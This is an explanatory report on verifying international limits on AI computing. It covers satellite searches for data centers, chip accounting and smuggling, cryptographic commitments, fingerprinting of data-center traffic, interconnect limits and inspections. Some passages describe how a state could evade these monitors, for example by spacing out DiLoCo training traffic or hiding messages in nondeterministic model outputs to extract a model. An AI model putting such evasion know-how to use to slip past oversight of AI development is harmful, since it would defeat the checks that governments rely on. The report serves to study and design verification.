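Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI data centers. Its researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report or a social media post, and then look for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

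The researchers estimate a site's size by counting its cooling units and measuring their fans. At one Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. Air quality permits are also useful because they often list the number and size of the diesel generators.

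Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimates of the power for a site's computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, the true figure is probably between about 70 and 140. Some errors are larger. The researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

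In November 2025 the database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The newest estimate of its share, for 3 December 2026, is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The world total is uncertain. It comes from financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales figures are often unavailable, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

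The chance that a search would find a hidden cluster could be higher or lower than 46%. It could be higher because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so much of the missing 54% is at sites it has not tried to find. An intelligence agency with better images and intercepted messages might also find much more. The chance could be lower because the database depends heavily on announcements and permits, which a state would be unlikely to publish for a secret site.

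Epoch AI says it is more likely to miss data centers under 100 megawatts, because they attract less news and take up less land, although together they could hold a lot of compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings or city centers and lack the usual outward signs. It also compared company announcements with images of two large sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, and found that they did not always match. Satellites are thus quite good at testing whether a declaration is correct, since they can be pointed at the sites it lists, but less good at testing whether it is complete.

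### What disappears as a cluster shrinks

*How to Catch a GPU* works out how the outward signs of a data center weaken as it gets smaller, using a rounded figure of 1 kilowatt per chip. The last column gives a 2023 estimate of how many data centers of all kinds a searcher would have to tell apart.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centers above this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
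| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, odd on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket | No separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data center can fit into 2,000 square meters, and a cooling tower on a building that small would be conspicuous, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one. A 1-megawatt data center uses the kind of cooling equipment that many mid-sized buildings have.

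Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested an automatic classifier on satellite images of data centers. It recognized every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis. Another method might find the smaller sites that this classifier missed. Larger sites may also be missed, since Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

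Electricity records could also help locate a hidden cluster, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A steady load of 130 megawatts would therefore draw attention without revealing what was using it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, even suggests visiting every aluminum smelter to make sure none has become a secret data center.

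### Counting chips from factory to rack

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centers, partly because developers can spread training over several smaller sites. A chip has to come from somewhere, whatever building it ends up in, so a verifier can draw up a material balance for a country's chips:

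Unaccounted for = (made + imported) − (exported + destroyed) − counted in racks

Chips are separate, countable items, so the expected gap between the records and a count is zero. In this respect they are much more like Iraq's imported Scud missiles than its anthrax.

The supply chain helps inspectors even more. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processor chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. For most countries, then, inspectors would get the total number of chips to account for from foreign suppliers, whereas inspectors in Iraq often had to get the equivalent total from Iraq itself.

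These companies' records can also be checked against one another. A factory that made more AI chips than it reported would need more memory than its reported output could explain, and the memory suppliers would have sales records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international registry of chip production, which inspectors would compare with factory logs, customs papers and large cloud companies' purchase records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity and recording each transfer until the chip is destroyed. Inspectors could then ask about particular missing chips, which they could rarely do with Iraqi shells.

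Secretly making advanced chips would be very hard today. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that a factory able to produce them would be too large and complex to keep secret. If that is right, and every new chip goes into the registry, the main problem is finding the chips sold before the registry began.

### Where the ledger leaks

There are many of those older chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is.

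Resale makes the records less reliable. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers have a strong reason not to leave accurate paperwork. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is inferred.

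An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was just as uncertain. It put the number for 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. The cases that investigators can document in detail are often small. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted chips as part of much larger contracts.

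Many smuggled chips may be running in ordinary commercial data centers rather than secret clusters, and a government that joined an agreement could declare them. But it may not know about all of them, since the buyers had good reason to keep quiet. An honest government could therefore leave thousands of chips out of its declaration, much as Iraq's army lost track of old chemical shells. The verifier would not know what total to expect either, since Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide.

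Chips also wear out, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how quickly. Suppose a country has two million chips and 2% fail each year. It would scrap 40,000 a year. If it shredded them with no inspectors present, the verifier would face the same difficulty as with Iraq's unilateral destruction. The verifier could avoid most of this difficulty by counting every chip as working until someone had witnessed its destruction. But that rule can only apply from the day the agreement starts, and there may be nothing left to inspect of a chip that went to a recycler in 2024.

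When a country makes its own chips, the starting count of how many exist comes from the country itself. This mainly concerns China, whose output is still limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Some of the chips on every silicon wafer are defective, so a factory could also hide working chips by reporting them as rejects. If it made a million chips and reported that 60% worked when 62% did, 20,000 working chips would go unreported. Inspectors inside the factory could test the rejects and watch their disposal, but they could not do this for chips discarded in past years.

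### What 20,000 missing chips could do

If a state had acquired two million H100s and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, a very good result by the standards of weapons inspection, 20,000 chips would still be unaccounted for. Running those chips would take about 26 megawatts.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Training keeps chips busy only part of the time, so assume 40% utilization. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, and the total is:

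20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

This total is six times the 10^25 operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The chips would pass that threshold in about 15 days. With 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use for training, an H100 works twice as fast, so the total would be about 1.2 × 10^26.

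Whether 99% is good enough depends on the limit in the agreement. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which 20,000 H100s could perform in a day and a half at the 16-bit rate. *How to Catch a GPU* compares two other proposals that set the limit at 10^27, which would take the same chips four years. A verifier could therefore tolerate this gap under a loose limit but not under a strict one. If inspectors had matched UNSCOM's record with the Scuds, accounting for all but 2 of 819, about 5,000 chips would be missing, and those could still reach 10^24 in about six days.

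As with the missing shells, the gap does not show that the state is hiding 20,000 chips. Some may have burned out, and a reseller may have recorded others twice.

A MIRI researcher thinks a monitoring program could find the vast majority of existing chips and guesses that it would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but says nobody knows the actual number. The guess allows for chips that owners hide before an agreement starts and for clusters of hardware not designed for AI, such as gaming chips.

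Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. At that rate, about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips would remain unfound.

| H100-equivalents missing | Basis | Power | Operations in 90 days |
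|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Low end of the MIRI guess | 13 MW | 3 × 10^25 |
| 20,000 | 1% of two million | 26 MW | 6 × 10^25 |
| 300,000 | 1.5% of 20.2 million | 390 MW | 9 × 10^26 |
| 500,000 | High end of the MIRI guess | 650 MW | 1.5 × 10^27 |

The high end of the MIRI guess is slightly more compute than the world's largest AI data center had at the end of 2025. The two larger figures are also worldwide totals, and no single government is likely to control all the missing chips, so these figures overstate what one accused state could have. But even the lowest figure is enough to exceed the EU's threshold in about a month.

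### Larger sites and smaller needs

The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024 the largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a hidden cluster of 20,000 would have been a fifth of its size. Colossus 2 now has almost 1.5 million, and the same cluster would be little more than 1% of that. To match the leading developers in secret, a state would need close to a gigawatt of power, which would be extremely hard to hide.

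The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms. Suppose it halves every year, and that a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100s today. After four years it would take 6,250, drawing about 8 megawatts, which is below the size at which Clymer's classifier stopped working. Controls on large clusters would do little to slow this algorithmic progress. The MIRI researcher cites an early study in which about two thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

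Chips are also becoming more efficient. The power record has doubled only every ten months, which implies that each unit of compute at the largest sites needs about 30% less power every year. A hidden cluster made of chips that went missing before an agreement would not benefit from later efficiency gains, and its chips would gradually fail.

Which trend matters more depends on what the accuser fears. If it fears falling behind, the growth of the largest sites is reassuring, because a hidden cluster makes up a shrinking share of the total. The AI Futures Project relies on this when it calculates that a covert project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But if the accuser fears a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, it doesn't matter how far ahead everyone else is, and the search gets harder every year.

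An agreement could also weaken the first kind of reassurance. If it capped declared developers' training runs at 10^25 operations, a cheat with 20,000 chips could overtake all of them within weeks, at least in the size of its training runs. The scenario in *Introducing Plan A* avoids part of this problem by letting the cap rise over time.

### Looking for something that somebody is hiding

Nearly all these measurements come from data centers whose owners were not trying to hide them. Amazon and Google may keep some details secret, but they apply for permits and put their cooling equipment where satellites can see it. A classifier's success with such sites is weak evidence that it would find one that a government had designed to escape notice. *How to Catch a GPU* says that hiding a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but does not rule it out, and it calls active concealment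 "under-investigated".

The accused state may also control some of the evidence. Other states can observe it by satellite without permission, but they need access to its airspace to fly aircraft over it, and electricity records come from its power companies. Flights and electricity records are therefore most useful when the state cooperates.

Chip accounting gives searchers an outside estimate of how much they have yet to find, which the hunt for Iraq's weapons mostly lacked. If suppliers' records leave only 5,000 chips unaccounted for, a hidden cluster of 100,000 is very unlikely, however well the state hides buildings. Satellite searches can miss a disguised building, while chip accounting fails when sales records are incomplete, so finding nothing with both methods is stronger evidence than finding nothing in two satellite searches. The methods are not fully independent, because an intelligence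 service that can hide a data center might also be able to buy chips through front companies.

Governments could estimate the odds of detecting a hidden cluster in advance. One team could conceal a modest cluster somewhere in its own country, and another could try to find it without knowing its location. Several such trials would give a better estimate than photographs of the known cluster in Memphis. The results would still depend on how the first team chose to hide its clusters, and another government might have better methods.

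## Declarations, records and access a state could offer for its AI computing

Outsiders searching for a hidden training cluster can find only what the state has failed to hide. The state could offer much more, including an account of its chips, logs of what the chips did, and access for inspectors. The evidence on such arrangements is limited to engineering designs and a few small tests. Designs can show what a verifier would learn if everything worked, but not whether the arrangements would work against a government trying to cheat.

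### What a verifier has to check

Baker and colleagues would have a verifier check that declared work is truthfully described and allowed, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that no unknown data centers exist.

A cheating state needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If a verifier would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data center only 30% of the time, the verifier's chance of catching a careful cheat is about 30%.

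Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover every check by itself, so that the others serve as backup.

| Layer | Declared uses | Hidden uses of known data centers | Unknown data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign certificates of what they ran | Gaps in the certificates reveal other work | Chips refuse to run forbidden work |
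| Taps on network cables | Traffic should match the declared work | Unexplained traffic reveals other work | Inspectors track chips from factory to scrap |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors rerun random parts of the work | Chips use more power than the declared work needs | Sealed servers refuse to run forbidden work |
| Whistleblower programs | Researchers report false declarations | Researchers or operators report extra work | Builders or suppliers report the site |
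| Staff interviews | Answers conflict with the declaration | Answers conflict with the logs | Answers reveal an unlisted site |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages | Spies and intercepted messages | Spies and intercepted messages |

Nobody can attach a tap or a meter to a data center they don't know about. For such sites, the technical layers therefore depend on tracking the chips, or on locks installed in the chips before they disappeared.

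Chip security features are not yet reliable enough for verification. In 2020, researchers broke a certified Intel security module, and Baker and colleagues cite several similar failures by other companies. Chips already in use may have flaws that nobody can repair, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Verification programs that rely on people need little new technology and could start much sooner. For the next few years, a state that wants to show it has no hidden cluster will have to rely mainly on chip records and access to its staff.

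### Records to start before an accusation

Records that a state creates after an accusation are weak evidence, because a guilty state would have a strong reason to fake them. The state therefore has to start keeping records before anyone suspects it.

It would begin with a baseline inventory, listing every AI chip in the country with its serial number, owner and location. Inspectors can check such a list without visiting every rack. Suppose the state lists two million chips but has secretly moved 20,000 of them, or 1%, to a hidden site. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that all 300 are in place is:

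0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If 1% of the declared chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Inspectors should name the chips they want to check only once they are on site, or the state could truck those chips back in time. Serial numbers also have to be hard to fake.

This test cannot detect chips that the state never listed. To find those, the verifier has to compare the inventory with suppliers' sales records, which smuggling makes unreliable. A state whose companies bought smuggled chips also has a reason not to list them, since doing so would reveal the smuggling. An agreement could remove that reason by promising not to punish anyone for chips declared by a certain date.

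Some governments will object that a list of their data centers would show adversaries what to target. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest that special hardware could let a verifier monitor military chips closely without learning where they are.

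After the baseline, the state would record every chip transfer. Buyer and seller would each report the serial numbers, and the two reports should match. Baker and colleagues would allow exemptions for people who own only a few chips. But if purchases of up to 100 chips went unrecorded, 200 front companies could collect 20,000, so even small sales should count toward the national total.

When chips fail, the state would keep them in sealed storage until inspectors could watch them being destroyed. Storing them for a few months is a nuisance, but it avoids the mistake Iraq made in 1991, when it destroyed banned weapons without inspectors present and later struggled to prove it had done so.

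Construction records are most useful if inspectors can compare them with the building while it is being built. The IAEA does this at nuclear plants to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centers. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, since either could supply chips that do not appear in the power records. Keeping similar records on other large electricity users would help too, because those buildings are the most likely to attract a false accusation.

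### Proving that a record is old

A state can use a cryptographic commitment to prove that it has not rewritten its records. It puts a file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short number called a fingerprint. It gives the fingerprint to the verifier and keeps the file. If a dispute arises years later, the state hands over the file and the verifier repeats the procedure to check that the fingerprints match. Changing a single digit in the file would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

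The state can therefore commit to an inventory now without revealing where its chips are. It should add a long random number to the file before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, a verifier with a good idea of what the file contains could fingerprint its guesses until one matched. The verifier should accept only one commitment for each site and period, or the state could commit to both a true and a false inventory and later reveal whichever suited it.

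A commitment proves that a record is old, but not that it was true. Iraq's document about destroying warheads at Nibai would still have been false if Iraq had deposited a fingerprint of it the day it was written.

Early commitments do make lying harder, though. A lying state has to settle on its false account before it knows what suppliers, satellites or former employees will reveal, and it can't change that account afterwards the way Iraq did several times.

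### Checking a past month at a data center

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to all data entering or leaving a data center. Its design puts a gateway device on every cable to the outside world. The device fingerprints the traffic and sends the verifier only the fingerprints. The state can confirm that nothing else is going out to the verifier by using optical splitters, which divide a beam of light so that two parties can read it. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

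Suppose the data center answers questions from customers, and each packet of data carries one token, a word or piece of a word. The device makes one fingerprint for every 150 packets. Answer A is 120 tokens long and answer B is 70. The first fingerprint covers all of A and the first 30 tokens of B, and the second starts at token 31 of B. The state keeps the questions and answers and records which tokens each fingerprint covers.

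Months later, an auditor picks the first fingerprint. The state looks up what it covered and sends both questions and their answers to a secure computing facility. The facility reruns the declared model on the questions, rebuilds the 150 packets and fingerprints them. If the new fingerprint matches the old one, the declared work accounts for that traffic. The auditor learns whether the fingerprints match without reading the answers.

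A verifier learns little about the rest of the month from one matching fingerprint. But if many randomly chosen fingerprints match, and the verifier knows roughly how long the declared work should take, it can infer that the chips had little time left for anything else.

The state would have to store all this data. For a site with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

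The design has a serious leak. The same model on the same chips does not always produce the same words, so the facility would have to tolerate small differences, and a state could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a state could smuggle about 40 megabits a second out of a site with 200,000 chips this way, enough to extract a secretly trained one-terabyte model in less than three days. Developers are learning to make models give exactly repeatable answers, which would close most of the leak.

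The gateway also has to be the only way for data to leave. It can't stop a technician from carrying out a hard drive, so guards and cameras would have to do that. Nobody has built the device yet, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

### Telling training from other work

A simpler method measures how much data servers exchange, without reading it. During training, each server calculates corrections to the model from its own share of the data, and the servers must keep combining those corrections. Servers that answer customers' questions can work separately. A limit on traffic between servers should therefore block large-scale training without affecting ordinary use.

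Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested interconnect limits on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, in a project that a MIRI researcher supervised. They trained two language models, then ran models that generate text, images and video. They also tried to evade the limits with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server trains alone for 500 steps before exchanging results.

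| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| DiLoCo training | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |

A traffic limit of 1 megabyte a second separated both kinds of training from everything else, except for a brief surge when a model first loads onto the chips. Even DiLoCo, which cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, exceeded the limit.

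However, the DiLoCo run did not spread out its bursts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also set an alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. A developer who spread out the traffic could stay below that limit and still send 100 gigabytes in 50 hours. At the rate they measured, the ordinary run would have sent that much in about 80 minutes, so evading the alarm would slow training about 36-fold. That is tolerable for a small experiment, but a three-month training run slowed by the same factor would take nine years. The limit would still work against large runs, unless developers find ways to train with much less communication.

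Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring software runs on the inspected state's machines. They did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. This training consists largely of generating answers, so its traffic may look much more like ordinary use. The right limit also depends on the equipment. They estimate that a group of 72 chips serving a large model would need about 1.4 megabytes a second, which is over the limit that worked for four chips.

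### Known sites and unknown ones

Perfect logs from every declared data center do not show that there are no undeclared ones. A state with a secret cluster could also keep perfect logs at its declared sites, so such logs are about equally likely whether or not a secret cluster exists (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Cankaya and colleagues therefore leave undeclared clusters out of their design.

Counting chips helps because, as Harack and colleagues point out, every chip the verifier can account for leaves fewer for hidden use. But better logs at the declared sites won't reveal chips that are missing from the suppliers' records.

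### Visits and conversations

Routine visits let inspectors read the meters, check the seals and look for missing chips. They also make a refusal more informative, as the Additional Protocol does for nuclear inspections.

Inspectors need a right to enter suspect sites at short notice. Baker and colleagues treat such visits only as a supplement, because somebody has to identify the site first, and a state might put a data center underground or under water. But hiding it that well would require specialist builders, which would increase the number of people who could reveal it.

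Staff need a safe way to talk to the verifier, which Iraq's weapons experts lacked. Baker and colleagues propose that the state regularly send all its relevant staff to an office that the verifier has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Each employee could review the parts of the declaration about their own work and tell the verifier whether they were accurate. A state representative could be present but would not be able to see the screen.

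The state might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. The verifier could check the staff's names against those on published papers and test whether they know what their jobs require. It could also offer rewards or asylum, paying only for reports it can confirm independently, so nobody profits from an invented accusation.

The chance that an insider reports a hidden cluster depends on how many people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 100 people know about a cluster and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If only 20 know, it falls to 18%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, which is optimistic for a police state, where the same fear may keep everybody quiet. The number of people who need to know may also fall as AI takes over more of the work.

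### What to do with an ambiguous finding

Inspectors will sometimes find that a chip is missing or that the power grid has an unexplained load. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the verifier would investigate the site or organization, perhaps by checking many more chips there or interviewing more staff.

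After that, it could ask for access that the agreement normally rules out, such as permission for its own people to read the state's code. In an emergency, it could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computing during the investigation. A shutdown would stop any violation at declared sites, but it would be very expensive, and a hidden cluster would keep running. Governments could also impose part of a penalty when a finding is unresolved, which would discourage a state from combining many small, ambiguous violations into a large one.

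Such a scale gives an innocent state steps it can take even though it cannot prove a negative. Iraq lacked one for most of the 1990s. The early steps work only if both sides have agreed on them beforehand, because a new demand made during a crisis looks like an ultimatum.

### Better monitoring and better spying

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

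Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept and how much spying it should risk, and that neither came from a seismologist. He expects the same dispute over AI, because scientists can measure how often a monitoring system would miss a violation, but science cannot determine what miss rate is acceptable.

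Opponents of a nuclear test ban used real technical doubts to argue against it. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though nobody was sure how practical this was. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters emphasized the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Similarly, opponents of an AI agreement will always be able to describe one more way to hide a computing cluster.

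Daley also argues that better monitoring makes better spying possible. A series of reports that record only a data center's compliance with the rules could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A rival could store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI. A state that fears this shares less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Critics of the agreement then demand more access, which makes the state more afraid of spying. More powerful monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model the difficulty comes from the access itself.

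To slow this cycle, Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they collected. The gateway that transmits only fingerprints is an attempt at this, although their number might still reveal how busy a site was. Daley also wants independent teams to test claims about evasion under rules both sides have accepted, so that a new demand for access has to be based on a weakness they have tested. Governments could start joint technical tests before they negotiate a treaty. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban, but Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

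He adds that inspectors must detect a forbidden training run before the state copies the finished model, because they can't undo it afterward. He therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge a suspicious run, and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the breach.

The MIRI researcher who estimated how many chips a monitoring program would miss is more optimistic. He argues that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than physical impossibility. He thinks leaders who believed that superintelligent AI might kill everyone would accept intrusive inspections and spend billions of dollars improving them.

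Such a fear would probably weaken Daley's cycle, because a government sufficiently afraid of AI would worry less about spies. But few leaders seem that afraid, and political will can't quickly make untested equipment reliable. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centers compute, and that developing the ability to do so might take a few years of serious effort. Governments that wait for a crisis to create political will may not have that much time.

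### An unexplained 30-megawatt building

Suppose satellite images show a new building with large cooling units and a 30-megawatt power supply. The state did not include the building in its declaration of data centers. By the figures given earlier, it could run about 15,000 H100s, enough for nearly 5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A rival accuses the state of hiding a training cluster. The state replies, truthfully, that the building is a cryptocurrency mine.

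In the first version of the story, the state has all these arrangements in place. When the verifier asks for an explanation, the state opens construction and power records that match a fingerprint it deposited two years earlier. Inspectors arrive the next day, so a guilty state would have had to replace almost 1,900 servers with mining machines overnight. The operator shows the inspectors the cryptocurrency it has mined, which they can check quickly and with near certainty. Meanwhile, another team compares the state's chip inventory with suppliers' records and finds too few chips missing to fill such a building.

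In the second version, the state has no inventory and no old records. It produces construction plans, but it could have drawn them up last week. The two governments argue about access for two months before inspectors get in. The inspectors find mining machines, as they would have on the first day, but a guilty state could have used those two months to replace its AI servers with mining machines.

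Suppose the accuser starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the building is a training cluster and a 10% chance that the state has one somewhere else instead. An innocent state would pass a visit 90% of the time, and so would a state whose cluster is elsewhere. If the cluster is in the building, the state would pass a next-day visit 5% of the time and a late one 80% of the time. The chip count would come out clean for 90% of innocent states and 30% of guilty ones. If the visit and the count are independent, the accuser should end up here:

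| What may be true | Before any check | Prompt visit and clean chip count | Late visit, no chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster in the building | 50% | 2% | 47% |
| Cluster somewhere else | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| No cluster | 40% | 90% | 42% |

Total suspicion falls from 60% to 10% in the first version but only to 58% in the second, even though in both the state is innocent and the inspectors see the same machines.

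The prompt visit leaves little doubt about what is in the building, but by itself it would raise the chance of a cluster somewhere else from 10% to 19%, because the accuser would shift some of its suspicion to other sites. Only the chip count lowers that chance again. Even then, if the accuser considers a hidden cluster ten times as bad as carrying out an attack, its suspicion ends up just below the 10% threshold for attacking.

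The state would be in a harder position if the building housed a secret but permitted military computer, and it might refuse a full inspection even with the arrangements in place. Inspectors could still offer to count the chips and measure the traffic between servers without looking at what the computer was working on. The state would then have to choose between revealing the computer's size and remaining under suspicion.

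### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which say that the dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits" and that the next exchange is due in November. The quoted passages contain nothing about declaring chips, inspecting data centers or verifying anything else.

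Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

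The incident channel could help somewhat with verification, since a government could use it to ask about an unexplained building before making a public accusation. The understanding on military decisions would be much harder to verify than a limit on training. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even after five years of serious work, because armed forces will not let a rival examine how their weapons operate. Counting chips would not help, because it can't show whether an officer considered a decision or simply approved the computer's recommendation.
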